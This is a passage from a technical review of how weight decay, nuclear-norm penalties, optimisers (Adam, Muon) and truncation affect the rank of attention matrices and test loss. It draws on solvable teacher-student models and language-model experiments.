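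The theory describes the limit of large d, with m and p₀ growing in proportion to d, n growing in proportion to d², and T fixed. n grows as d² because W, a symmetric d × d matrix, has about d²/2 free entries. A sequence of T tokens has T(T+1)/2 different scores, but adding a constant to all of them leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the output determines one fewer number. A sequence of two tokens therefore gives two numbers, and about d²/4 such sequences are enough to determine W.

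### Noise from finite data and a cutoff from weight decay

The group's main result about the spectrum is that the trained W has the same eigenvalues, statistically, as

η × ReLU(S₀ + δZ − εI).

Here I is the identity and Z is a symmetric random matrix whose eigenvalues lie between −2 and 2. Training recovers a distorted version of the teacher's matrix. Finite data add noise of size δ, and weight decay lowers every eigenvalue by the cutoff ε, as in the earlier linear example. The ReLU then sets negative eigenvalues to zero, and η rescales the rest. With plenty of data, δ shrinks like d/√n and ε like λd²/n, so using four times as many sequences halves the noise and quarters the cutoff.

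An eigenvalue s of the teacher can be distinguished from the noise only if it is larger than δ. It then appears in W as an outlier, at s + δ²/s before the cutoff. A direction with half the eigenvalue therefore needs four times as much data to be detectable.

Suppose that d = 100, that S₀ has eigenvalues 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and that δ = 0.25. The noise eigenvalues then range from −0.5 to 0.5. The first three teacher eigenvalues appear at 2.03, 1.06 and 0.63, and the fourth is lost in the noise. What remains in W depends on the cutoff.

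The group splits the part of the test error that more data could remove into four terms, building on *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Overfitting is the error from noise eigenvalues that survive the cutoff. Underfitting is the error from teacher directions missing from W. Approximation error comes from teacher directions that W contains, but with the wrong size or a slight tilt. The table gives these three terms for the example as squared distances between W and S₀, with η = 1.

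| Cutoff ε | Rank of W | Overfitting | Underfitting | Approximation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50 | 3.13 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 3.57 |
| 0.4 | about 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 1.24 |

Lowering the rank from 50 to 8 cuts the error to a sixth because it removes noise. Lowering it further to 2 doubles the error, because the cutoff now removes a real direction and shrinks the others too much. The rank-8 matrix, the best of the three, has twice the teacher's rank.

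The fourth term, mismatch, concerns the overall scale η. When the teacher's scores are noisy, the best prediction is a slightly flatter attention pattern than S₀ gives, so the best η is below 1. A student that fits the noisy labels exactly has η close to 1, which makes its attention too sharp. This error disappears once there is too much data for the student to fit exactly.

In this model, each outlier in the spectrum of a trained W corresponds to an eigenvalue of S₀, so one can interpret the outliers as features the head has learnt and the rest as noise. Simulations with d = 200 agreed with the predicted spectra. With the fewest sequences, most eigenvalues were zero. With more sequences, the noise spread out, and with much more data the spectrum separated into a group that matched the teacher and a group of noise. A very low rank can thus mean that the head has learnt very little so far.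 The interpretation also assumes that tokens vary equally in all directions. In a real model, where they don't, an eigenvalue might stand out for other reasons.

### Training the factor or the product

The most direct test of the low-rank explanation is to change only how W is parameterised. The group compared the student above with one that trains a symmetric W directly, with weight decay on its entries. The second student can represent everything the first can, and more, but its penalty is the Frobenius norm, which does not favour low rank.

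The comparison used d = 100, a teacher of rank 5 (κ₀ = p₀/d = 0.05), sequences of two tokens and Δ = 0.05, so the variance of the noise in the scores was about 2% of the signal's. The student that trained the factor K had a clearly lower test error at every sample size. Each student had its own weight decay, chosen by cross-validation, so a badly tuned penalty does not explain the difference. The theory agreed with simulations using Adam, averaged over eight runs.

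For teachers of very low rank, training the factor takes on the order of d·p₀ sequences, while training the product takes on the order of d². With d = 100 and p₀ = 5, that is 500 sequences versus 10,000, up to constants.

The constants matter at this size. The table gives the formulas' predictions for how many two-token sequences the student needs to recover S₀ perfectly when the teacher has rank 5. These numbers are for training without label noise and with weight decay so weak that it only affects which exact fit the student learns.

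| | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Training W directly | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| Ruling out negative eigenvalues, with no preference for low rank | 1,370 | 126,000 |
| Training the factor K | 460 | 6,200 |
| Best possible method | 240 | 2,500 |

(The formula printed for direct training gives d²/2, or 5,000 sequences at d = 100. It counts one number per sequence, and two-token sequences supply two.)

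The second row shows that the two students differ in two ways. The student that trains K can only learn a matrix KKᵀ without negative eigenvalues, which matches the teacher because S₀ cannot have them either. This constraint alone nearly halves the data requirement. The preference for a small nuclear norm accounts for the remaining drop, from 1,370 to 460 at d = 100 and from 126,000 to 6,200 at d = 1,000. So most of the advantage at large d comes from the low-rank preference. A head with separate K and Q can have a W with negative eigenvalues, so it would not automatically benefit from the constraint.

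The advantage also depends on the teacher's rank. At d = 100, a teacher of rank 50 requires about 2,100 sequences with the factor and 2,500 without it, and at full rank the two numbers are equal.

The last row comes from the earlier paper by Boncoraglio and colleagues, who computed the lowest error that any method could reach if it knew how the teacher was generated. They also trained a student with the same head dimension as the teacher, using Adam and no weight decay. It recovered S₀ at the theoretical minimum number of sequences. With fewer sequences, single runs had a higher error than the optimum, but the average of the matrices from several random starts matched it. They note that nobody yet understands why gradient descent does so well here. This result is not clean evidence for an implicit bias, because the head dimension already imposed the right rank.

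The results also cover a teacher with completely sparse attention, which puts all its attention on the highest-scoring token. The label then shows only which token scored highest, not by how much. Even the best possible method never recovers S₀ exactly from finite data, and its error falls roughly as d²/n. For two tokens and a low-rank teacher, no method does better than guessing until there are about 0.56 × d × p₀ sequences, or 280 in the example. With a soft teacher, the best method would already have recovered S₀ by then. A sparse target pattern therefore makes W harder to identify in this model.

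### When weight decay almost vanishes

The recovery thresholds are for noise-free labels. The student should then fit the labels exactly, so very weak weight decay does no harm. Very weak weight decay is also the closest the model gets to an implicit bias, because the penalty only determines which exact fit training finds.

With noisy labels, the same choice can make more data harmful. The group analysed this for teachers whose i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i^γ, so that there are a few strong directions and many weak ones. When d ≪ n ≪ d² and weight decay is weak, the removable part of the test error behaves like

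(n/d)^(−1 + 1/(2γ)) + (n/d²)^(2/5).

As n grows, the first term falls because the student finds weaker and weaker directions, while the second rises because the student has to fit more noise. For γ = 1 and d = 1,000, ignoring constants, the two terms are equal at about 21,500 sequences. Beyond that point, extra data increase the test error until n approaches the largest dataset that the student can fit exactly, about d²/8 = 125,000 sequences. Past that size, the error falls again. Throughout this rise, the student is the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm, but that does not stop its test error from growing.

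A well-chosen weight decay removes the rise. The error then falls like n^(−1 + 1/(2γ)), which is the best rate established for problems of this type. For γ = 1, doubling the data cuts the error by about 29%. The formulas match those that Defilippis and colleagues found for two-layer networks with quadratic activations, and they also explain why learning can look sudden. Each teacher direction enters W when the noise and the cutoff drop far enough, and strong directions enter first.

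This result complicates the answer to the original question. The low-rank preference gives its full benefit when someone tunes the penalty to the noise, which is explicit regularisation. The version that resembles an implicit bias reliably helps only when the labels are clean or the noise is small compared with the signal still to be learnt.

### What supports the calculations

The group calls its main results claims because it only sketches the proof. The argument first rewrites training as a search over matrices W without negative eigenvalues, with a penalty on the nuclear norm. It then replaces the products of token embeddings in the scores with independent random matrices, a step that mathematicians have proved for sequences of one token. Finally, it analyses an algorithm called approximate message passing. A few equations describe the algorithm's progress exactly when d is large, and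 they give δ, ε and η.

*The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding theorem for a single token without softmax. In that case, if the head dimension is at least d, every local minimum of the loss is global, so gradient descent that converges to a minimum has found the best one. With the same data, the test error is also the same for every head dimension from d upwards, provided the strength of weight decay is adjusted to match.

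With several tokens and a softmax, there is no such guarantee about local minima, but simulations with Adam at d = 100 closely matched the predicted test error for head dimensions of both 75 and 100. According to the theory, the head dimension affects the error only when it is smaller than the rank that training would otherwise choose. The proof also requires a further condition, which held in every case checked numerically. The split of the error into four terms and the formulas for slowly decaying eigenvalues rely on an extra conjecture that the equations stay accurate when n does not grow like d².

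Several assumptions limit how far the agreement between theory and simulation applies to language models. Apart from the noise, the teacher is the same kind of head as the student, so the student can always represent the rule. The value–output matrix is the identity, the tokens have no structure of their own, and the sequences in the experiments have two, three or five tokens. Changing the sequence length T mainly changes how many useful numbers a sequence supplies, and the error curves for the three lengths nearly coincide after correcting for this, but the theory still requires T to be much smaller than d. Most importantly, the preference for low rank comes from weight decay. The results show that this preference can lower test error, but not that gradient descent would favour low rank without a penalty.

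### How gradient descent gets started

All these results describe the lowest point of the loss, but not how training reaches it. Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026) studied this in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*. Their student sees a new sequence at every step, like a language model in its first pass over the data, and starts with a W that contains no information about the teacher. They asked how many sequences the student needs before W overlaps noticeably with S₀.

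The loss depends on only a few averages, such as the overlap between the two matrices, but the training path depends on infinitely many, because the rate of change of each average involves a more complicated one. If this chain is cut off, the resulting error shrinks exponentially with the number of levels kept.

The answer depends on the parameterisation. If training adjusts W directly, the loss may have no slope towards the teacher when W has zero overlap with it. In that case, W stays uninformative for at least on the order of d² log d sequences, or about a million for d = 400, ignoring constants.

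Tied keys and queries avoid this trap. KKᵀ and the teacher's matrix both have only non-negative eigenvalues, so they overlap a little from the start even if none of their directions match. That overlap gives the loss a slope, and after about d² log d sequences the student has begun to learn the teacher's directions. In simulations with single tokens and d = 400, both kinds of student learnt when the output was a linear function of the score. With two more complicated functions, only the student with tied keys and queries learnt.

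The result is conditional for real heads, which have separate keys and queries. KQᵀ can have negative eigenvalues, so an initial overlap with the teacher isn't guaranteed. At first, training quickly changes the average score that a token gives itself, while the overlap hardly moves. If this change gives the loss a slope towards the teacher, learning starts on the d² log d scale. Otherwise the student stays stuck on that scale. In simulations with d = 800, students with separate keys and queries escaped increasingly slowly on the same two complicated functions.

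This qualifies the expectation in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* that separate keys and queries would not behave very differently from tied ones. The minimum may well be in a similar place, but training takes a different route to it. Xu and colleagues call the effect of the parameterisation an implicit bias of the architecture, but it concerns whether the head starts to learn, and they do not show that training leads to low-rank matrices. Their proofs also exclude a teacher of fixed rank, such as rank 5 in a model with thousands of dimensions, because they assume that no single direction accounts for a fixed share of the matrix. The proofs need strong weight decay to keep the weights bounded, although the simulations worked without it.

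### Low rank that comes from noisy examples

A head can also end up with a helpful low-rank matrix without a penalty or factors. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2025) studies a head without softmax that must solve a new regression task in each sequence. The sequence contains L examples of inputs x with answers y = w·x plus noise, followed by one more input whose answer the head must predict. The task vector w has d entries and differs between tasks, but all the vectors lie in the same r-dimensional subspace. A head that has learned this subspace can ignore every other direction.

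Under some simplifications, the head's prediction becomes xᵀBŵ, where ŵ is a rough estimate of w from the examples and B is a single matrix that merges all the trained weights. Although training minimises only the squared error, Takanami and colleagues calculate that B behaves as though its squared Frobenius norm were penalised, with a strength proportional to d/L.

The penalty comes from the errors in ŵ. With L examples, each entry of ŵ is off by random noise with a variance of about d/L relative to the size of the true entries. These errors point in all d directions, including those that no task uses. Any part of B that acts on an unused direction adds noise to the prediction, so training removes that part. Within the subspace, training moves B towards the identity. For long sequences, B becomes the projection onto the subspace, which has rank r.

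To test this, they gave the head the exact w during training in place of the estimate. With d = 40 and a random starting point, the error on new tasks did not fall when the tasks filled only part of the space, while heads trained on noisy estimates improved as L grew. Exact task vectors have no component in the unused directions, so training leaves B at its random initial values there. At test time ŵ is noisy again, and those values let the noise through.

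B has low rank because the tasks span r directions and the penalty removes B's components in the others. The low rank here comes from structure in the data, which shows that a head can benefit from low rank without any preference for a small nuclear norm.

The benefit applies to tasks from the same subspace. Suppose there are d/2 distinct training tasks, 4d² training sequences with many examples each, and 4d examples in each test sequence. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.

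| Rank r of the tasks | Error on new tasks in the subspace | Error on tasks from the whole space |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1d | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 0.5d | 0.15 | 0.73 |

A lower rank makes the head better at the tasks it was trained for and worse at all others. The head can find the subspace only if the training tasks are varied enough. When the tasks are drawn from all d directions but there are still only d/2 distinct ones, the error is 0.15 on the training tasks and 0.73 on new ones.

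Takanami and colleagues derive their formulas with the replica method, a technique from physics that is not fully rigorous, but numerical experiments agree closely with the formulas. In a one-layer head with softmax, errors on tasks from the subspace also fell as r fell. However, the head did not show the sharp change that the theory predicts when r equals the number of distinct tasks, and on tasks from the whole space it did worse than always predicting zero.

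## Changing the rank of trained transformers and comparing test loss

In the solvable models, one could switch off the preference for low rank without changing anything else, but no setting does this in a Transformer trained on real data. Weight decay, the choice of optimiser and removing singular values after training all change the rank, but each also changes something else that affects test loss. How much one can learn about rank from such an experiment depends on what else changed.

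### Weight decay on the attention layers alone

Kobayashi and colleagues set the decay for the attention and feed-forward layers separately. They trained models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, and otherwise followed the GPT-3 recipe. As in their recall task, stronger attention decay lowered the average rank of both W and the value–output matrix. The table gives the test perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

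| Feed-forward decay | Attention decay 0 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 12.01 | 11.98 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.01 | 11.94 | 11.95 | 11.94 | 11.89 | 11.97 |
| 0.025 | 11.89 | 11.90 | 11.90 | 11.80 | 11.92 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.71 | 11.68 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.65 | 11.62 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

With the usual feed-forward decay of 0.1, perplexity falls from 11.72 to 11.67 and then rises to 11.70 as attention decay increases. The standard errors in that row are 0.02 to 0.03, so the row alone gives almost no evidence of a dip. (Each entry averages three or five runs; the paper gives both numbers.) But an attention decay of 0.1 gives the lowest perplexity in all five rows. If attention decay had no effect, the chance of the same value being best in every row would be about 1 in 625. The dip is therefore probably real, but small. Averaged over the rows,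 raising attention decay from 0 to 0.1 lowers perplexity by 0.6%, while raising feed-forward decay from 0 to 0.25 lowers it by about five times as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that some pressure towards low rank helps and too much hurts. A change in step size relative to the weights could also explain this result. Adam takes steps of roughly the same length however large the weights are, so if decay halves the size of a matrix, each step turns it about twice as far. Decay therefore acts partly like a higher learning rate, and the table doesn't test this explanation because every run used the same learning rate. The value–output matrix also lost rank, so the dip can't be attributed to W.

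These models trained on less than one pass over the Pile, so any improvement in their perplexity on new text is very unlikely to have come from memorising less. If low rank helped at all, it helped them learn more from each token, which is the sample-complexity form of the proposal.

### Decay at ten times the usual strength

Han and colleagues repeated the test with larger models and a wider range of weight decay. They pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Most runs used 20 tokens per parameter, and one group of OLMo-2 models used 140. At the default decay of 0.1, both W and the value–output matrix were nearly full-rank, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues saw a clear reduction in rank at the same setting. In the 1B OLMo-2 model, a decay of 1.0 cut the pseudo-rank of W roughly in half, but the value–output matrix stayed close to full rank. In the Llama-2 models,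 the value–output matrix kept its rank at decays up to 1.0. At higher decays, both its rank and the models' performance collapsed.

The rank may be high at a weight decay of 0.1 partly because the random starting weights are still there. The shorter OLMo-2 run takes about 14,300 steps, at a learning rate that peaks at 0.0004 and then declines. Over the whole run, a decay of 0.1 shrinks the starting weights to about 73% of their original size, while a decay of 1.0 shrinks them to about 4%. Random K and Q matrices give W a pseudo-rank close to the head dimension, as the untrained baseline for Llama 2 showed. Some of the halving in rank could therefore come from the random start fading, rather than from decay removing directions that training added.

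This explanation doesn't account for the fully trained OLMo-2 1B model. That model trained for far more steps at the default weight decay, so almost nothing of its starting weights can remain, yet its attention matrices are also nearly full-rank. Training must have filled in many directions, which is direct evidence against the idea that ordinary language-model training ends at a low-rank W.

The effect on validation loss depended on how much text the models were trained on. With 20 tokens per parameter, the best decay was 0.5 for the two smaller Llama-2 models and 0.6 for OLMo-2. For the 4B Llama-2 model it was 1.0, the largest of the three values tried. In these runs, a lower-rank W went with better predictions up to a point. With 140 tokens per parameter, a lower-rank W went with worse predictions.

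| Decay in the long OLMo-2 run | Validation loss | Accuracy on five benchmarks before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% |

The loss at a weight decay of 1.0 corresponds to about 10% higher perplexity than at 0.1. A preference for simpler matrices may help when text is scarce relative to the number of parameters and hurt when it is plentiful. Another possible explanation is that strong decay makes a model forget faster, which would hurt a long run more than a short one. In AdamW, each step shrinks everything that earlier steps contributed, so at a decay of 1.0 and a learning rate of 0.0004, a contribution falls to about a third of its size after 2,500 steps.

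Han and colleagues computed the training loss by running the finished model over the text it had trained on, so any gap between validation and training loss comes from memorising text that the model saw once. In the shorter OLMo-2 runs, this gap shrank steadily as decay rose to 1.0, but validation loss was lowest at 0.6. Above 0.6, decay narrowed the gap only because it raised the training loss faster than the validation loss, so the model with the smallest gap was not the one that generalised best.

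They then fine-tuned the models on reasoning, language understanding and safety tasks. Stronger decay during pretraining helped on these tasks, even for the long pretraining run. The models pretrained at 0.3 and 1.0 did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning than the one pretrained at 0.1, despite their higher loss beforehand. The best value was 1.0 for the short runs and 0.3 for the long one. Higher decay kept its advantage when they varied the pretraining learning rate and the fine-tuning learning rate, decay and batch size.

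Han and colleagues conjecture that a lower-rank W keeps a model from fitting noise in its pretraining text and so leaves it more adaptable, but they call this explanation correlational. Only decay varied between the runs, so decay caused the better fine-tuning results, but it changed more than the rank of W. For example, linear classifiers could read topic and sentiment more accurately from the activations of models with higher decay, at every layer, and this accuracy correlated strongly with results after fine-tuning. Nobody has yet changed the rank of W in these models while holding the activations fixed.

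### Penalising singular values directly

Two methods from 2026 apply a nuclear-norm penalty to the stored matrices themselves, so they change rank more deliberately than ordinary decay does.

*Spectral Weight Decay* trains a Llama-style model with 257 million parameters on web text, either with no decay or with the nuclear-norm penalty at a strength of 0.7. The penalty divided the average entropy effective rank by 2.17 and raised validation loss by 1.10%. Halving the effective rank therefore did little harm to the model's predictions, but it did not improve them. The average covers every weight matrix except the embeddings and the output layer, so it includes the feed-forward layers and does not measure the W of any head.

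The effect of lowering rank on loss depended on when the penalty began. In a 124-million-parameter model that had already finished ordinary training, 1,000 further steps with the penalty cut the effective rank by only 15.9% and raised validation loss by 2.46%. A finished model evidently uses much of its rank, even though a model trained with the penalty from the start can work with less.

The gains came from a different experiment, in which some of the training labels were wrong. The researchers took BERT-base, an older Transformer with 110 million parameters, and trained its last four blocks for 25 passes over text-classification data. They compared two penalties on the change from the pretrained weights, its squared Frobenius norm and its nuclear norm. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test data when 60% of the training labels had been replaced at random.

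| Dataset | No penalty | Frobenius penalty | Nuclear-norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 44.1% | 78.4% | 81.1% |
| DBpedia-14 | 73.7% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| Yahoo Answers | 41.0% | 61.3% | 65.9% |
| Yelp Review Full | 29.8% | 38.6% | 42.8% |

The nuclear-norm penalty performed best on every dataset. It also performed best at the lower noise levels of 10%, 25% and 40%, though by a smaller margin. This agrees with the solvable model, where a preference for low rank helped most when it was tuned to the noise. This result comes closest to showing that a preference for low rank improves generalisation in a real Transformer.

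Most of the improvement, though, comes from penalising the change at all. On AG News the Frobenius penalty accounts for 34 of the 37 points. The researchers chose the penalty strengths on clean validation data at 60% noise. The lowest noise level they tried was 10%, so the lead with clean labels is unknown. The penalty also covered the feed-forward matrices. The researchers suggest that low-rank changes leave less room to memorise wrong labels, but this is an interpretation of the accuracies.

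*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* applies a similar penalty to modular addition, where the model must learn (a + b) mod 97 from some of the 9,409 possible pairs. The model has two layers and uses QK-Norm, so ordinary decay on K and Q has little effect on the attention scores. At the same strength, the low-rank decay step has the same Frobenius norm as the ordinary step but a different direction. For example, if a matrix has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, an ordinary step of 10% leaves its stable rank at 1.38. A low-rank step of the same size subtracts about 0.23 from each singular value and lowers the stable rank to 1.30.

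With the new decay and 40% of the pairs used for training, the stable rank of the query and key matrices fell from about 35 to 3 within 500 steps, and test accuracy passed 95% within 3,000 steps. With ordinary decay, the stable rank stayed around 25 and accuracy remained below 50% over the same period. The new decay also succeeded with less data and over a wider range of strengths.

The effect on unseen examples is large, and the rank fell before the accuracy rose, though that order alone doesn't prove that the lower rank caused the improvement. The comparison with ordinary decay is also uneven. Ordinary decay succeeded only where both the decay and the share of training pairs were large, but the strongest value tested was 0.05, half the usual setting for language models, so a stronger one might have closed the gap. Ordinary decay also applied to the embeddings, while the new decay did not.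 The paper is a preliminary draft without results over several random starts.

### What Adam and Muon favour

Changing the optimiser changes the rank without a regularisation penalty, so it tests implicit bias more directly than changing weight decay does. Muon replaces each gradient matrix with one that has the same singular directions but equal singular values, so the weights move as far along weak gradient directions as along strong ones.

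For linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent selects the max-margin solution under the Frobenius norm, while an exact version of Muon selects the one under the spectral norm (the largest singular value). *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) illustrates the difference with a single training input whose score, 2W₁₁ + W₂₂, must be at least 1. The table also includes the nuclear-norm solution.

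| Norm kept small | W₁₁ | W₂₂ | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (K and Q trained separately) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Frobenius (gradient descent on W) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| Spectral (exact Muon on W) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2 |

The spectral norm depends only on the largest singular value, so raising the others up to that size does not increase it. Muon should therefore favour high rank. Splitting W into K and Q would not restore the preference for low rank. For a given W, the larger of the two factors' spectral norms is at least the square root of W's spectral norm, and can equal it. Keeping both factors' spectral norms small therefore does not stop the smaller singular values of W from growing to match the largest. No theorem yet covers this case for softmax attention.

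Adam's implicit bias does not favour a particular rank. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, cite proofs that on separable data Adam converges to the solution whose largest entry in absolute value is smallest. A 2×2 matrix of ones has rank one, and flipping one sign gives a matrix of rank two, but the largest absolute entry is 1 in both. In their own theorem, on regression with a single input x and target y, a simplified Adam ends at y sign(x)ᵀ/‖x‖₁ and Muon at yxᵀ/‖x‖². Both matrices have rank one, so the theorem shows that the two optimisers reach different solutions but does not explain why they would produce different ranks.

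Practical Muon only approximates the exact version, and Wu and colleagues prove that this approximation can erase the exact version's bias. It divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm plus a small constant, 10⁻⁷ by default, and then applies five rounds of a polynomial to make the singular values more equal. When the gradient becomes much smaller than the constant, the division no longer brings its norm close to 1, and the polynomial acts almost like multiplication by a fixed number. The update is then nearly proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent, and the classifier converges to the Frobenius max-margin solution.

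Language models are far from this limit. Each round multiplies very small singular values by about 3.44, so five rounds multiply them by about 485. The update stays flat until the norm of the gradient falls below roughly 10⁻⁷/485, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The gradient of a linear classifier on separable data eventually becomes that small, but the gradients of a language model that never reaches zero loss do not. In practice, it matters more that the five rounds only partly flatten directions that carry less than about 0.2% of the gradient's norm.

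Measurements on language models fit the prediction for exact Muon. Qu and colleagues trained two models with 561 million parameters on about 11 billion tokens, one with Muon and one with Adam, and tuned them to similar benchmark scores. The query, key and value matrices had notably higher stable rank under Muon. *Spectral Weight Decay* also found a higher effective rank under Muon than under Adam at the same ordinary weight decay of 0.1. In that paper, forcing the rank down raised validation loss steeply under Muon but only gently under Adam.

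The two models of Qu and colleagues are a useful test of whether rank matters because their benchmark scores were matched. Fine-tuning each on Wikipedia text with its own optimiser cut perplexity to 71.6% of its starting value for the Muon model and 71.0% for the Adam model. The models therefore adapted almost equally well despite a clear difference in rank. This is evidence against the conjecture that low rank makes models adaptable, though Qu and colleagues measured the stable rank of stored matrices, not the pseudo-rank of W.

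Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026), in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, found that small language models trained with Muon had higher rank and lower validation loss than those trained with AdamW. An AI system carried out the study and wrote all but one section of the paper. It trained a language model with 124 million parameters for 5,000 steps under each optimiser. One measure of the effective rank of the attention input projection, the square of the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares, was 58.0 under Muon and 22.2 under AdamW. The projection's nuclear norm was 656 under Muon and 386 under AdamW.

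On a small vision Transformer that classified CIFAR-10 images, the order reversed and AdamW did better than Muon. Muon kept its stable rank on both text and images, while AdamW's collapsed only on text, so AdamW did worse in the one setting where it gave clearly lower rank. Beneventano and colleagues suggest that a flat spectrum helps when the task needs many directions at once.

The optimisers differ in too many ways for this comparison to establish anything about rank. The larger language-model runs used a learning rate of 0.0006 for both, but the same rate produces steps of different sizes. For a 768×768 matrix, an Adam step that moves every entry by the full learning rate is about 28 times as large in Frobenius norm as a plain Muon step. The spectral figures come from a single run per optimiser, and the image and text experiments differ in data and task as well as outcome.

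### Cutting or capping rank

Truncation avoids the problems of training by setting the smaller singular values of some matrices in a finished model to zero and measuring the loss again. Kobayashi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment of this kind by Sharma, Ash and Misra, who found that lowering the rank of feed-forward matrices improved a language model's reasoning, while lowering the rank of attention matrices mostly hurt it. Similarly, Llama 3 8B fell to chance level when small singular values were removed from its value matrices.

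Later compression methods do much less damage, especially when training has prepared the model for compression. *Spectral Weight Decay* takes a 124-million-parameter model trained with the nuclear-norm penalty and reduces its matrices to low rank using several methods.

| Method | Compression | Validation loss | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.1129 | 30.0% |
| Plain truncation | 1.43× | 3.1488 | 30.0% |
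| SVD-LLM | 1.42× | 3.1325 | 29.9% |
| Dobi-SVD | 1.21× | 3.1336 | 30.1% |

SVD-LLM, which uses the model's activations to choose what to keep, raised loss by 0.6%. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, barely changed. Reducing a matrix's rank to its entropy effective rank preserved quality, but reducing it further degraded quality sharply.

Truncation shows whether a trained model still depends on certain directions. It can't show whether a model trained without them would have generalised better, because the rest of the trained model has adapted to them. Truncation also need not lower the rank of any head's W. The model stores the keys of its 12 heads in one 768×768 matrix, and each head uses a slice with 64 columns. If that matrix is truncated to rank 250, for example, every slice can still have rank 64.

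Fine-tuning with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, caps the rank of the change in the weights instead. It freezes the pretrained weight matrices and adds a trainable matrix of fixed low rank to each. With rank-8 updates to both K and Q, the change in a head's W has rank at most 16, whereas full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B could change it by a matrix of rank 128. Qu and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on that model, using Adam for both.

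| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 61.7% | 59.6% |
| Code (HumanEval) | 35.6% | 27.9% |
| Common sense | 67.5% | 67.4% |

The cap did not improve any of the three, and it lowered the result on code by nearly eight points. LoRA did help in one case, reaching lower perplexity than full fine-tuning when Qu and colleagues used Adam to fine-tune the model they had pretrained with Muon. They attribute this to LoRA's smaller updates, which disturb less of what the model learned in pretraining. LoRA changes both the rank and the size of the updates, so either could be responsible.

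### The experiments side by side

The table puts the language-model results on a common scale, the percentage change in loss, and adds modular addition for contrast.

| What changed | Model | Rank | Result on held-out data | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention decay 0 to 0.1, Kobayashi and colleagues | 125M | lower in W and value–output | loss 0.2% lower | relative step size |
| Attention decay 0.1 to 0.25, same study | 125M | lower still | loss 0.1% higher | relative step size |
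| All decay 0.1 to 1.0, Han and colleagues | OLMo-2 1B, long run | W about halved in shorter runs | loss 3.7% higher | activations, forgetting of earlier steps |
| Nuclear-norm penalty, *Spectral Weight Decay* | 257M | effective rank divided by 2.17 | loss 1.1% higher | feed-forward layers |
| Truncation with SVD-LLM, same study | 124M | each matrix cut to its effective rank | loss 0.6% higher | feed-forward layers |
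| Low-rank decay for ordinary decay, *Low-Rank Decay* | two layers, modular addition | stable rank 3 instead of 25 | accuracy above 95% instead of below 50% | which parameters decay |

Lower rank made little difference or did harm when models saw fresh text. It clearly helped on modular addition and on BERT with wrong labels, where models went over a small dataset many times and could memorise it. The proposal about implicit bias should apply most directly to this kind of repeated training on a small dataset. But in both cases where lower rank helped, an explicit penalty created the preference for it, and in the modular-addition model ordinary training did not find the low-rank solution within the same number of steps.

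### A low-rank bias that picks a worse classifier

Even without a penalty, training can also lead a network to an undesirable low-rank solution. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies a simplified model of a deep network, such as a ResNet for images, followed by linear layers. The features of each training example are free parameters, and L weight matrices turn them into one score per class. Training minimises the usual classification loss with no weight decay.

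The familiar outcome with one weight matrix is neural collapse, in which the class directions spread as far apart as possible. For ten classes, any two directions are about 96 degrees apart, and the score matrix has rank 9. A rank-2 alternative places the ten directions evenly around a circle, with neighbouring directions 36 degrees apart.

Depth favours the second arrangement because products of low-rank matrices shrink more slowly. If a matrix has Frobenius norm 1 and r equal singular values, each of them is 1/√r, and multiplying L + 1 such matrices gives singular values of (1/√r)^(L + 1). Each extra matrix therefore shrinks the singular values by a factor of 3 at rank 9, but only 1.41 at rank 2. The low-rank scores are larger for the same parameter norm, and with enough depth this makes up for the narrow angles. The table gives the smallest lead of the correct class over any other when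 every matrix has norm 1.

| Number of weight matrices L | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse, rank 9 | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.0041 | 0.0005 |
| Evenly spaced on a circle, rank 2 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.0068 | 0.0034 |

With four or more weight matrices, the circle has a larger margin than neural collapse, so it is the better solution by the criterion gradient flow follows. Arrangements of intermediate rank overtake neural collapse sooner. In simulations with ten classes, the effective rank of the trained scores fell as depth increased. Training does not always lead to low rank, because neural collapse remains a local optimum and wide networks with random starting weights tend towards it.

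The low-rank solution reaches a lower training loss by making more confident predictions, although it separates the classes less well. Garrod and colleagues suggest that it may overfit more and generalise worse. In the simplified model they can only infer this from the angles, because the features are free parameters defined only for the training examples, so there are no new inputs on which to measure error. The result also applies only loosely to a single attention head, because the head's W is a product of two matrices. This corresponds to L = 1, where neural collapse still has the lower loss.

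## Testing whether sparse attention carries over to unseen sequences

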